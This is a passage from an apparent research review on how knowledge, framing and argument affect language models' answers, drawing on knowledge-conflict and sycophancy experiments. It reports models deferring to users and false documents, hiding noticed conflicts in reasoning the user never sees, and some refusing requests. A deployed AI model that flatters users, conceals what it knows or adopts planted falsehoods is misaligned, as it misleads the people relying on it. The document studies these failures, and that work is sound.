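| θ = 0 | 50% | 73% | 27% | 46 points | 12% | 38 points |
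| θ = 3 | 95% | 98% | 88% | 10 points | 73% | 22 points |

In log-odds, the gap between frames and the drop from the argument are both exactly 2 in both rows. In probability, both effects are smaller when the answer is firmer, but the framing effect shrinks more. The two frames move the answer in opposite directions from its starting point, while the argument moves a firm answer back toward the middle, where probabilities change fastest. If knowledge only made answers firmer, a researcher looking only at probabilities would conclude that it protects better against framing than against argument, the reverse of the hypothesis.

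The original hypothesis holds only if m grows with knowledge. At θ = 3, a frame of m = 3 would produce probabilities of 99.8% and 50%, a gap of about 50 points, so the push would have to triple to keep the gap near the 46 points it had when the model was undecided. The weighted sum of considerations gives one reason to think m could grow. In the Klan rally example, m was 1.6 for the viewer with views on both free speech and disorder, and 0.8 for the viewer who had never thought about disorder.

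The effect of user pushback follows a similar pattern in real models. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, had models judge 240 short moral scenarios and then had a user state the opposite opinion. The opinion changed a model's answer about 40 percentage points more often when its repeated answers had been split than when they had all agreed. A bare opinion is a weak form of argument, so this supports the extended formula only indirectly.

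Researchers should therefore report changes in log-odds as well as flip rates. Flip rates measure how often users will get a different answer, and changes in log-odds measure how strongly the frame or argument affected the model. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, separated the two for 56 open-weight models. They took the log-odds of a true answer against a false one, then measured how far the log-odds fell when the prompt endorsed the false answer. The answer flips only if the fall is larger than the initial log-odds.

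Log-odds have a different problem, because they depend on s. In De Marez and colleagues' study, models trained to follow instructions had a typical margin 10.75 higher than the same models before that training, and pressure moved them 2.67 further. But the trained models' log-odds were also spread 3.9 times as widely across questions, and after dividing by the spread, De Marez and colleagues could no longer detect a difference in sensitivity. Comparisons between models need this kind of adjustment, or a knowledgeable model that gives more extreme probabilities will seem more sensitive to everything.

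### Measuring what a model knows

The greatest risk in measuring knowledge is confusing knowledge of a field with commitment to one answer, which the formula already represents as θ/s.

Consistency over repeated samples is an imperfect measure of knowledge, because a model can make the same mistake 100 times. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) asked seven models multiple-choice questions in medicine, economics and business, up to 100 times each. A user then suggested a new answer, which was always wrong. On economics questions, the models switched 10.1% of the time if all their samples had agreed and 37.6% if they had not. For medical diagnosis, the figures were 29.0% and 39.6%. This is good evidence that commitment to an answer makes a model less likely to abandon it, but the study counted switches whether or not the first answer was right.

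A model's stated confidence is unreliable because models are poor at assessing themselves. Researchers can use the model's probabilities instead, but these vary with the length and phrasing of the prompt. The probability of an answer also rises when the model sees that it gave that answer earlier. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found that showing Gemma 3 12B, a small Google model, its own earlier answer raised its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

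Another approach uses the fame of the person or thing in the question. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, used Wikipedia page views to estimate how often a fact appeared in a model's training data, and edits to Wikidata, a public database, to estimate how consistently sources reported it. Across 450 questions the two measures were uncorrelated, and only page views predicted whether models resisted a text that contradicted the fact. But Augenstein reports that how often a fact changes predicts resistance better than its popularity does. The difference may come from the questions, since Jeripity Venkata's were mostly about stable facts such as who directed a film. A fact about a famous person may also be obscure, such as who a senator's father is. And knowing who directed one famous film doesn't show that a model knows much about cinema.

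Larger models generally know more, but they also tend to reason better and follow instructions more closely. De Marez and colleagues compared the smallest and largest models in each family and found that the larger ones had firmer correct answers, whether or not they had been trained to follow instructions. The larger models were slightly more sensitive to pressure than the smaller ones when trained only to predict text, but less sensitive when also trained to follow instructions. If size were used as a measure of knowledge, knowledge would seem to have opposite effects on sensitivity depending on later training.

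Accuracy on other questions from the same field is the measure closest to the definition of domain knowledge. It can still reflect general ability, so researchers should also test the model on an unrelated field, much as Wood and colleagues checked what their students could recall about psychological research. Many models have also seen popular test questions in training, as Augenstein notes, and may have memorised the answers. New questions would avoid this problem.

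Specialist training is the only one of these approaches that lets researchers assign knowledge instead of observing it. They could train one copy of a model on medical texts and another on the same amount of legal text, then test both on medicine and law. The medical texts might also teach the model the disputed answer or a cautious manner, or weaken its habit of deferring to users. To avoid teaching the answer, researchers could remove texts on the disputed treatments, and they could use the copy trained on law to measure what further training does by itself. They could then check that the training had worked by testing accuracy on related questions. This seems the best option, though it is expensive and requires access to the weights.

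### Factual questions and value judgments

Argument tests work best on factual questions, because researchers can check whether a model that changes its answer has corrected an error or given in. Huang and Zhang did this with arithmetic problems. When a user stated the opposite answer, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers more often than right ones, by 51 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5 abandoned right answers more often, by about 17 points. A flip rate alone would not show this difference, because it counts both kinds of change together.

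Emphasis framing only works on questions where several considerations compete. This rules out factual questions, such as what the capital of Australia is, but includes decisions about a painful treatment or a Klan rally. Such decisions usually have no agreed answer against which to score a change in the model's judgment.

Taking the evidence on argument from factual questions and the evidence on framing from value judgments can produce a false result. Knowing more usually makes a model surer of the answer to a factual question, so θ rises, but it may leave the model just as unsure about a moral dilemma. Using the numbers in the table, the effect of an argument would fall from 38 points to 22 as knowledge grew, while the effect of a frame would stay at 46. Knowledge would appear to protect against argument but not framing, even though neither a nor m had changed.

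Models also differ in whether an opposing opinion sways them more on moral or arithmetic questions. In Huang and Zhang's study, the same opposing opinion raised Haiku 4.5's rate of changed answers by 13 points on the moral scenarios and by about 70 on the arithmetic. GPT-5 mini's rate moved by 38 points on the moral scenarios and barely at all on the arithmetic. Combining a study of moral questions with a study of arithmetic could therefore give opposite answers, depending on the model.

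### A direct test

A direct test would use the same questions for both halves of the hypothesis. Practical decisions that depend on both facts and priorities are probably the best compromise. For the patient considering a treatment, the versions might be:

- a neutral question that gives the 60% success rate, the relief from pain and the monthly hospital visits;
- a paraphrase of that question with no slant;
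- two emphasis frames with the same facts, one dwelling on the relief and the other on the visits;
- the neutral question plus the objection that the trial counted only people who finished the course.

The versions should differ in nothing else. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, notes that inputs on the same topic often differ in structure and expressed certainty as well as in framing. The paraphrase shows how much answers change with any rewording, and repeated sampling shows how much they vary when the prompt is unchanged. That variation can be substantial. When Huang gave GPT-5.6 Luna identical prompts some days apart, its answers matched only 85.6% of the time.

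The argument and the frame should also be of similar strength. Researchers could adjust them in a pilot with a poorly informed model until each shifted the log-odds by about the same amount relative to the neutral question. They should also ask the model to estimate the treatment's chance of success, to check that the objection about the trial lowers this estimate and the emphasis frames do not change it.

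Experiments should control for prior commitment, because argument tests usually challenge an answer the model has just given, while framing tests usually ask a fresh question. Kumaran and colleagues had Gemma 3 12B choose between two latitudes for a city, receive advice supposedly from another model, and answer again. The model changed its answer 13.1% of the time when its first answer was visible and 32.5% when "xx" replaced it. When the advice contradicted the first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. If researchers showed models their earlier answers only in the argument condition, they could easily mistake this reluctance to change a visible answer for an effect of knowledge. They should test both arguments and frames in a fresh question and after the model has answered.

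The original hypothesis predicts that, among models with the same initial leaning, those that know more will move less under the argument and more under the frames. Holding the leaning constant serves the purpose that measuring the need to evaluate was meant to serve in people. The weaker version predicts that models that know more will move less under both, with a larger proportional reduction for the argument. Testing either version requires several levels of knowledge, because the relation may be hump-shaped. It also requires many questions, and taking more samples of the same questions is a poor substitute. Huang's study had 1.35 million trials, but its margins of error had to be based on at most 18 dilemmas.

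## Knowledge-conflict experiments: contrary text against what a model knows

One way to test the argument half of the hypothesis is to contradict something a model knows and see whether its answer changes. The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any documents, and record its answer.
2. Write a text that supports a different answer.
3. Put the text in the prompt and ask the question again.
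4. Count how often the model keeps its answer, adopts the one in the text, or gives some other answer.

Many researchers report a memorisation ratio, which is the number of answers a model keeps divided by the number it either keeps or switches to the text's answer. If a model keeps 30 answers out of 100, switches to the text's answer 50 times and says something else 20 times, the ratio is 30/80, or 37.5%. The flip rate is 70%, because it also counts the 20 other answers.

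Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, swapped names in passages, so that one said the United States declared war on Taiwan, rather than Germany, in 1917. Models still gave the original answer up to 20% of the time after training on one set of questions, and up to 75% after training on another. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, thought that swapping names made the passages incoherent, so they had ChatGPT write new contrary passages. Models readily followed these unless a second passage supported the model's own answer.

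Knowledge-conflict experiments first need to check that the model knows the fact, a step that is easy to neglect. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 open-weight models false statements such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked about the same fact. After reading a false claim about who wrote a book, the smaller and older models hardly ever named the true author. But they couldn't name the author without the false claim either, so they had no knowledge for the text to override.

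### Famous and obscure facts

If knowledge protects a model, contrary text should have less effect on facts that appeared often in its training data. Jeripity Venkata tested this on two open-weight models, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3, and three commercial ones, GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test used 450 questions from PopQA, a collection of factual questions about subjects such as people, films and books. The questions were in three groups of 150, based on their subjects' monthly Wikipedia page views. These were below 400 in the most obscure group and ranged from about 2,900 to 490,000 in the most famous.

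The contrary text was a single sentence, such as one naming David Nutter as the director of an obscure film that Gus Trikonis directed. In the first condition, the prompt contained only this sentence and the question. In the second, the prompt also restated the model's earlier answer ("You said ..."). In the third, the earlier answer appeared as the model's previous turn in a conversation, and the user then wrote that a new source disagreed. The table shows how often each model adopted the false answer in the first and third conditions.

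| Model | Sentence alone, obscure | Sentence alone, famous | After answering, obscure | After answering, famous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.3% | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97.3% | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.7% | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% |

When the sentence stood alone, four of the models followed it almost every time, however famous the subject. Once they had given their own answer, all but Gemini were much more likely to keep it if the subject was famous. The reminder did not reproduce the effect of a real earlier turn. GPT-5.5 adopted the false answer 98.2% of the time after the reminder, but 84.0% of the time in the conversation. DeepSeek's figures in the conversation overstate its resistance, because about a quarter of its responses gave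 neither answer.

This supports the first half of the hypothesis, but less clearly than the table suggests. Unlike the first condition, the conversation showed the model its earlier answer and announced a disagreement, and either could have made models more careful. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment with Gemma suggests that seeing the earlier answer matters a great deal, but that can't by itself explain why famous facts held up better than obscure ones.

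Fame is also only a proxy for knowledge. Without any contrary text, the models answered between 40% and 62% of the questions correctly, so the false sentence often contradicted an answer that was already wrong. In the reminder condition, Jeripity Venkata found that Llama adopted the false claim 56.6% of the time when its first answer had been right and 83.0% of the time when its first answer had been wrong. The other four models showed no significant difference, though most of them adopted the false claim so often in that condition that a difference would have been hard to detect.

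Some of the false sentences were absurd, such as one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a US senator. When Jeripity Venkata removed all 60 questions on which Llama had resisted the sentence alone, the effect of fame on Llama weakened but did not disappear. But spotting absurdities is one way knowledge ought to help. The best-informed students in Wood and colleagues' experiment resisted weak arguments far better than strong ones, and a model that knows who Rand Paul is may have the same advantage against a careless falsehood.

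The effect of fame varies between models. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment with capital cities, 17 of the 31 models were clearly more likely to keep the true capital when the country's name was common in everyday text. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model they tested, there was no relation. They suggest that a model trained on enough text may know even rare facts firmly, so fame no longer predicts how well it knows them. That would also fit Jeripity Venkata's results, since even a little-visited country is much better documented than an obscure film. Larger models kept memorised answers more often overall, though they differ from smaller ones in other abilities as well as in knowledge.

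### Following a document without believing it

A model that repeats a false claim from a document may be doing what the user wants. Jeripity Venkata took 100 of the questions and changed only the instructions. When told to use only the document and no prior knowledge, all five models gave the false answer essentially every time, whether the subject was famous or obscure. In other prompts, Jeripity Venkata warned the models that the document might contain errors and told them to rely on their own knowledge. GPT-5.5 then gave the false answer 6.1% of the time, Claude 7.6%, Gemini 11.8%, Llama 50.6% and DeepSeek 70.8%.

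Gemini evidently still had its own answers and could give them when asked. It had seemed the easiest model to mislead because it adopted the false answer about 95% of the time, even after answering a question about a famous subject. That behaviour was closer to deference than to a change of mind. Fame still mattered when Claude was told to use its own knowledge. It gave the false answer for 11.8% of the obscure subjects and none of the famous ones.

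*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports a similar result from a different task, in which models turned true and false structured data about Czech and Slovak subjects into prose. The AI judge that agreed best with human raters scored the texts about false data only 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than those about true data. A second judge found a gap three or four times as large, so some of the conflict that researchers measure may come from their choice of judge. By either judge's scores, the quality of the writing fell only slightly when the data contradicted what the models knew.

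Subtler changes to the prompt can also have large effects. Fouilhé and colleagues asked for the capital in several ways, including a plain question and an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of ...". The prompt contained the same false statement each time, but the phrasing changed how often Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by up to 95 percentage points. The rewording supplied no new fact, so this is evidence about framing rather than argument. The effect of fame never exceeded 31 points in Jeripity Venkata's conversations, so a different phrasing might have hidden or exaggerated it.

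Later training also affects how often a model keeps its memorised answers. In Fouilhé and colleagues' comparisons, the Qwen3 models kept them 12.7 points less often after further training than before it, while the Ministral models trained to follow instructions kept them 20.9 points more often. A comparison between a model that has domain knowledge and one that lacks it could easily pick up a difference caused by later training.

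### Persuasion scores

Counting adopted answers misses smaller changes in probability. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, proposed a persuasion score that compares the probabilities of all possible answers before and after the model reads a text:

persuasion score = Σ p(answer with text) × ln[p(answer with text) / p(answer without text)]

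The sum runs over the possible answers, and the score is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. If the text doesn't change the probabilities, the score is 0. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 90% and Lyon 10%, and a text changes these to 40% and 60%. The score is 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.1), or about 0.75 nats.

Despite its name, the score doesn't show which way the model moved. A text that raised the probability of Paris from 90% to 99% would score 0.07, although it only confirmed the model's answer. The score also isn't interchangeable with a change in log-odds. Falls from 99% to 50% and from 50% to 1% both change the log-odds by 4.6, but the first scores 1.61 nats and the second 0.64. Studies that use different measures can therefore reach different conclusions about whether a text has more effect on firm answers or uncertain ones.

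Du and colleagues also defined a susceptibility score, which averages the persuasion scores of many texts about the same person, place or thing. They expected it to be lower for familiar subjects. For example, if a prompt says that two people hugged, a model trained on text about Harry Potter should be less likely to call Harry and Voldemort friends than to call two strangers named Susie and Alia friends.

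To test this, Du and colleagues compared real names with invented ones, which a model cannot have learned anything about. They covered 122 kinds of fact and used the Pythia models, whose training text is public. In a version with 6.9 billion parameters, real names were significantly less susceptible for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact when the question was open-ended, and for 61 when it was yes-or-no. The researchers also counted how often each name appeared near the relevant answer in the training text, and susceptibility fell as the count rose (a correlation of −0.23). This is better evidence than page views that exposure in training makes answers less susceptible, though the relation is weak and the models are small by current standards.

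### Facts that change or are in dispute

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that models adopted answers from a text they were given more often for stable facts than for facts that change over time, such as who holds an office, or facts that remain in dispute. The reverse might be expected, since the training text contains several competing answers about changing and disputed facts. The study tested three models with about 7 billion parameters each and used how often people had edited a fact on Wikidata to estimate how changeable it was. Llama-2 adopted an answer from the text in 78% of cases for stable facts, 61% for changing ones and 64% for disputed ones. Mistral and Qwen2 also followed the text most often on stable facts and least often on changing ones.

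For Llama-2's answers about changing facts, a version of the persuasion score that compares whole answers by meaning had a correlation of −0.27 with the number of edits. Its correlation with page views was only about 0.10 in magnitude. Augenstein's statement that changeability predicts resistance better than fame is based on this comparison, but both predictors are weak. The number of edits accounted for about 7% of the variation, and all of Marjanović and colleagues' predictors together accounted for 14%.

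The model's own uncertainty had almost no predictive value, with a correlation of 0.003. This seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' finding that models switched less when their repeated answers agreed. One possible explanation is that a model can be uncertain for two reasons. It may know nothing about a subject, which should make it easy to persuade, or it may have learned several conflicting answers, which seems to make it harder to persuade. If both kinds of uncertainty are present, their effects might cancel out, leaving no overall correlation.

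In Jeripity Venkata's study, by contrast, the number of edits did not predict resistance and was unrelated to page views (a correlation of −0.002). But the study counted every edit to the Wikidata entry for a person or work, while Marjanović and colleagues counted edits to the particular fact. Editors may revise a senator's entry hundreds of times without changing the name of the senator's father.

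Neither result settles how knowledge affects persuasion. The models Marjanović and colleagues tested answered only 7% to 13% of the questions about stable and changing facts correctly when given no text. Most of the texts therefore corrected or replaced wrong guesses, so the high rates of persuasion on stable facts don't show that text easily overrides what models know.

### Documents that give reasons

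Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side Is Not Enough*, checked more carefully what the models knew. They used difficult multiple-choice questions in health, economics and psychology, and kept only those that all five models answered correctly at least 80% of the time. The models were GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. A language model then wrote a document supporting a wrong answer, with evidence and references.

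One question described a man with a stab wound to the chest and symptoms that pointed to blood pressing on the heart. The correct treatment was to drain the fluid around the heart, but the document recommended draining the space around the lungs. The patient's normal breath sounds were an obvious objection, which the document answered by saying that breath sounds can be misleading early on. This is much closer to an argument than a sentence naming the wrong film director is.

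In the first test, models read an encyclopaedia-style article, chose an answer and justified it in a few sentences. They adopted the document's wrong answer most of the time, even though they had shown they knew the right one. GPT-5.4 and Claude kept their own answers most often, while Gemini behaved more like the two open-weight models. Only about a third of responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. The models adopted wrong answers most often from the psychology documents, and also warned users about those documents least often.

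Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted the conflict substantially more often in their written reasoning, which the user may never see, than in the justification meant for the user. Claude noted it more often in the justification. In all five models, a response that mentioned the conflict was much more likely to keep the right answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and adopted the wrong answer anyway. A flip rate would count these responses the same as silent changes, although the user is much better off with the warning.

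Luo and colleagues also embedded the documents in realistic requests, such as updating an emergency department's protocol. They had the five models rate each document's plausibility from 0 to 3. As plausibility rose, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter. The share that completed the task rose from roughly 80% to nearly all, mostly because Claude refused the least plausible requests. GPT-5.4 refused less often but was the most likely to correct the claim while completing the task.

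The plausibility result is partly circular. A score of 3 meant that the content agreed with established knowledge, so a false document could get a 3 only if the models rating it missed the error. Those models then predictably failed to warn users about it. It is surprising, though, that they missed errors on questions they could answer. A detailed document may keep a model from using knowledge that it would use if asked directly.

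Luo and colleagues removed every question that any model found difficult, so their experiment cannot show whether knowing more would have reduced the damage. It does show that being able to answer a question did not fully protect a model.

### Right and wrong first answers

Resistance to contrary text is desirable only when the model's first answer was right. In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured two rates for six models in ten languages. The stubborn rate is the share of right answers that a model keeps after reading false evidence, and the persuasion rate is the share of wrong answers that it corrects after reading true evidence.

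On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, models kept an average of 28.4% of their right answers (the stubborn rate) and corrected about 85.5% of their wrong ones (the persuasion rate). They therefore kept only about 14.5% of their wrong answers, which is what we would expect if knowledge protects against false claims in particular. This pattern did not appear on PopQA, where models kept 13.4% of their right answers and about 19% of their wrong ones.

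Even the StrategyQA result has another explanation. The evidence was false in one case and true in the other, and models may accept true evidence more easily. The prompts also told models to answer from the text provided, which Jeripity Venkata's experiment suggests would lower the stubborn rate regardless of what a model knew.

Results from the two Qwen models hint that models accept fewer corrections as their knowledge grows, but don't consistently keep more of their right answers. On PopQA in English, the larger model answered 53.8% of questions correctly without evidence, compared with 32.6% for the smaller. It kept about the same share of its right answers (17.8% versus 17.1%) but corrected fewer of its wrong ones (78.3% versus 87.6%). On StrategyQA, it kept more of its right answers and also accepted fewer corrections.

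Testing a model in two languages varies what it can recall without changing its weights. On PopQA, the six models averaged 47% correct in English and 28% in Chinese. When shown contrary text, they kept 13.7% of their right answers in English and 16.4% in Chinese. This seems to count against the hypothesis, but the facts a model can recall in Chinese may be the ones it knows best. A fairer comparison would use only questions the model answers correctly in both languages.

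### Why a contrary document is not quite an argument

The experiments on fame and on real and invented names are the best support for the first half of the hypothesis. They suggest that contrary text is less likely to change a model's answer about a fact that appeared more often in its training data, but this finding concerns single facts rather than domain knowledge.

It is also unclear whether domain knowledge would help much against a bare claim. "The director is David Nutter" contains no reasoning to examine. Its only support is that someone wrote it down, and the model usually cannot tell who that was. An expert on cinema might notice that Nutter was working on something else at the time, but in most cases could only answer the claim with another assertion. If a user had made the claim, it would be the sort of unsupported opinion that researchers use to test for sycophancy.

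Arguments give a model more to check against what it knows. A model that knows trauma medicine could check whether normal breath sounds are compatible with the diagnosis in Luo and colleagues' document, and reject the recommendation if they are not. But reasons also make a false claim more convincing. In Fouilhé and colleagues' experiment, all 31 models were more likely to adopt the false answer when a coherent passage elaborating on the falsehood replaced the one-sentence version. Unrelated prose of similar length raised the rate in some models and lowered it in others, so length alone does not explain the increase. The protection fame gives against a single false sentence may therefore not extend to a well-made case for the same falsehood.

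These experiments also do not fully test the hypothesis, because flip rates cannot show why a model keeps its answer about a famous fact. In the formula from the previous section, the model might start with a stronger leaning (a larger θ), or the contrary text might push it less (a smaller a). To separate the two, researchers would need to compare changes in log-odds, ideally for both a bare contradiction and a reasoned one on the same questions. They should also use some naturally occurring documents, because Augenstein warns that artificial datasets exaggerate knowledge conflicts, which are rare in the text that search systems retrieve.

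## Sycophancy tests: pushback, named sources and sustained argument

In a sycophancy test, a person, usually the user, contradicts the model, whereas knowledge-conflict experiments use a document to do so. Sycophancy tests are also relevant to the part of the hypothesis about argument, though many of them include only someone's assertion, with no supporting argument.

The simplest sycophancy test includes a wrong belief in the first message, such as "I think the answer is B", and checks whether the model's answer changes. In another, the user objects after the model has answered correctly, often with just "Are you sure?" The longest tests go on for several turns, with a new appeal each time the model keeps its answer. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023), the usual starting point for this research, found sycophancy in five leading assistants across four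 kinds of task.

A model that resists one kind of pressure may not resist another. Huang and Zhang compared ten commercial models on moral scenarios, with users who either stated the opposite opinion or merely disputed the model's answer. The models' rankings under the two kinds of pressure were unrelated, with an average correlation of −0.01. Opposing opinions moved GPT-5 mini the most, but after a mild challenge it changed its answer only about 5 percentage points more often than usual. Claude Haiku 4.5 moved the most when challenged (22 points) but ranked in the middle when users stated the opposite opinion (13 points).

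A user's wrong belief can also make a model abandon a correct answer without adopting the wrong one. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) gave three Chinese models 12,165 yes-or-no questions drawn from real web searches, and let them answer "uncertain". When the user stated a wrong belief, DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning switched to the wrong answer on 12.1% of the questions it had got right, and to "uncertain" on 18.4%. Telling the models to judge independently of the user raised Qwen's accuracy by up to 7.2 points, but didn't raise accuracy for the other two models. In some settings, it caused more correct answers to change to "uncertain".

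### Claims from users, experts and other models

Shapira and colleagues asked whether models are especially influenced by the user or follow claims from any source. They gave four models (OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5) difficult multiple-choice exam questions from MMLU-Pro and kept those that the models answered correctly. They then added a sentence endorsing the most plausible wrong option, according to another model, Llama-3.3-70B.

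The sentence stayed the same except for its source, which might be the user, a friend, a professor, a textbook, several independent experts or a lookup tool. Models followed false claims from all of these. They followed apparently credible sources far more often than the user, and the user more often than a friend. They also adopted an unnamed source's answer more often when the prompt gave it a higher past accuracy (20%, 50% or 90%). The official output of a lookup tool was particularly influential, but most models were swayed nearly as much when the user reported what the tool had returned.

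In another test, the user and an outside source each endorsed a different wrong answer. Shapira and colleagues swapped which answer each one endorsed, so that neither had the more tempting one overall. When models changed their answer, they sided with the more trustworthy source more often than with the user, in many cases by a large margin.

Models might still agree with users to please them. To test this, the researchers told models either that the user would see the answer and might reply, or that only an independent grader would see it. In both cases the model's score depended only on accuracy. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount either way, and separate checks showed that models understood who would receive the answer. This is good evidence that models weren't deliberately seeking approval, but weaker evidence against a habit of agreeing left over from training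 for approval, since that habit could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, compared human experts with other AI systems as sources. They gave four models 300 questions each in reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. The prompt added that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or language models had all given a particular answer, which was right half the time. When nine experts agreed on a wrong answer, models gave that answer 37% of the time in reading comprehension, 39% in reasoning and 64% in moral judgment. When the sources were nine language models, the figures were 16%, 16% and 39%, and friends had about the same influence as language models. The moral judgment figures overstate this influence, because the models gave the "wrong" answer to between 13% and 38% of those questions even when they weren't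 told anyone else's answer.

For Llama 3.3 70B on reading comprehension, nine mistaken experts shifted the log-odds by 7.97, compared with 3.70 for language models and 2.31 for friends. The expert shift is enough to overturn an answer held with 99.9% confidence. When one expert and one language model disagreed, the four models tested rarely changed their original answer, but between 81% and 95% of the changes were toward the expert. When a friend replaced the expert, most changes were toward the language model.

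Bajaj and Tiganj treat this as a framing effect, because the experts in their prompts were no more reliable than anyone else. But the models had no way to detect that, and agreement among experts is normally evidence, so the label is more like part of an argument than a frame.

### Low sycophancy and stubbornness

A model that rarely defers to users may be good at recognising unsupported claims, or it may just rarely change its answers. Shapira and colleagues tested this with a new mix of questions, half of which the model had answered correctly before seeing a claim that endorsed a wrong answer, and half of which it had answered wrongly before seeing a claim that endorsed the right one. Opus 5 adopted the user's position 21% of the time and a credible source's position 27%. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%.

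Neither Opus 5 nor Sonnet 5 separated correct claims from false ones well. Half of the credible source's claims were correct, so a model that accepted exactly those would have scored 50%. Opus 5 accepted 27% of the claims, so it must have rejected at least 46% of the correct ones. Sonnet 5 accepted 98%, including at least 96% of the false ones. Opus 5 looks much better if one counts only deference to users, but resisting argument is good only if a model can still be persuaded by good arguments.

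The difference between the two might come from how firmly they held their first answers. To rule this out, the researchers changed the behaviour of individual models with instructions that warned against deferring to the user and mentioned no other source. For open-weight models, they also adjusted internal activity directly. These measures reduced deference to users, but they also made models less likely to follow credible sources. The two reductions were closely correlated (0.87 for the commercial models and 0.90 for the open-weight ones).

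Shapira and colleagues then looked for a shared cause inside two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each model they collected 512 examples in which it had given way to a user who suggested a wrong answer or cast doubt on a right one. They estimated what would happen to these replies if they set a single weight, w, to zero:

change in loss ≈ −w × ∂ℓ/∂w

The loss, ℓ, is higher when a reply is less likely, so a weight with a large positive score helps produce sycophantic replies. The researchers protected weights that mattered for ordinary factual answers and for following instructions. They then set the 1,000 highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, or about one weight in ten million.

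The pruned models gave way to users less often, even on new questions and under kinds of pressure not used to choose which weights to prune. They did about as well as before on tests of reading, factual knowledge and coding. But they also responded less to experts, reference works and tools, including when these would have corrected a mistake. They could still learn the meaning of arbitrary labels from examples in the prompt, so they had not lost the general ability to use context.

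When the researchers repeated the selection using only cases in which a model had followed a reliable source, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. By comparison, repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70–85%. Deference to users and openness to evidence therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights in these two models, but not all, so it may be possible to reduce one without the other.

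Training models to resist wrong suggestions has produced mixed results. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open-weight models to keep correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one. They also tested whether the models would still correct their own mistakes after reading a reference note. On a fact-checking task, the trained Llama-3.1-8B accepted wrong suggestions 32.9 points less often, but it also corrected its mistakes 53.7 points less often. On questions about obscure people and works, it accepted wrong suggestions 41.9 points less often and corrected its mistakes 9.6 points more often. Training for both goals together failed to improve both in 7 of the 16 combinations of model and question set.

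Some of the apparent trade-off may come from how little models can write before they answer again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, answered small open-weight models with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied the maximum length of their replies. With 96 tokens, or roughly 70 words, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Overall accuracy fell by 1.3 points after the challenge with short replies and rose by 5.7 with long ones. The general formula is:

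change in accuracy = (1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the share of first answers that were right, c is the share of wrong answers the model corrects, and k is the share of right answers it abandons. For Qwen3-4B with long replies, the change in accuracy is 0.34 × 43.2 − 0.66 × 13.6, a gain of 5.7 points. A model with the same c and k whose first answers were 90% right would lose 7.9 points, because it would have more right answers to abandon and fewer mistakes to correct. The same pushback would therefore do more harm to a more knowledgeable model even if knowledge did not change how models respond to it.

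### Where in training sycophancy appears

Developers start with a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and train it further on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. Many researchers blame the preferences for sycophancy, since people tend to rate agreement highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) supports this view with a proof that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the highly rated ones.

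Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, followed five families of small models through training, using 13 saved versions. They measured how far the right answer led the suggested wrong one in log-odds, and how much of that lead a claim removed. These correspond to the leaning (θ/s) and the effect of the argument (a/s) in the extended formula. Within each model, the amount a claim removed differed between firm and loose answers by a factor of two or three at most, while the lead varied much more, so firm answers withstood the claim mainly because they started with a larger lead.

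Yao and colleagues found that base models already gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who was "wrong almost every time". Across ten such pairs of claims, the order matched between base models and their finished versions in 196 of 200 cases. However, much of the influence did not depend on credibility. The sentence "One of the listed options is B", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor saying that the answer was B. A test without this control could mistake the effect of mentioning an option for persuasion.

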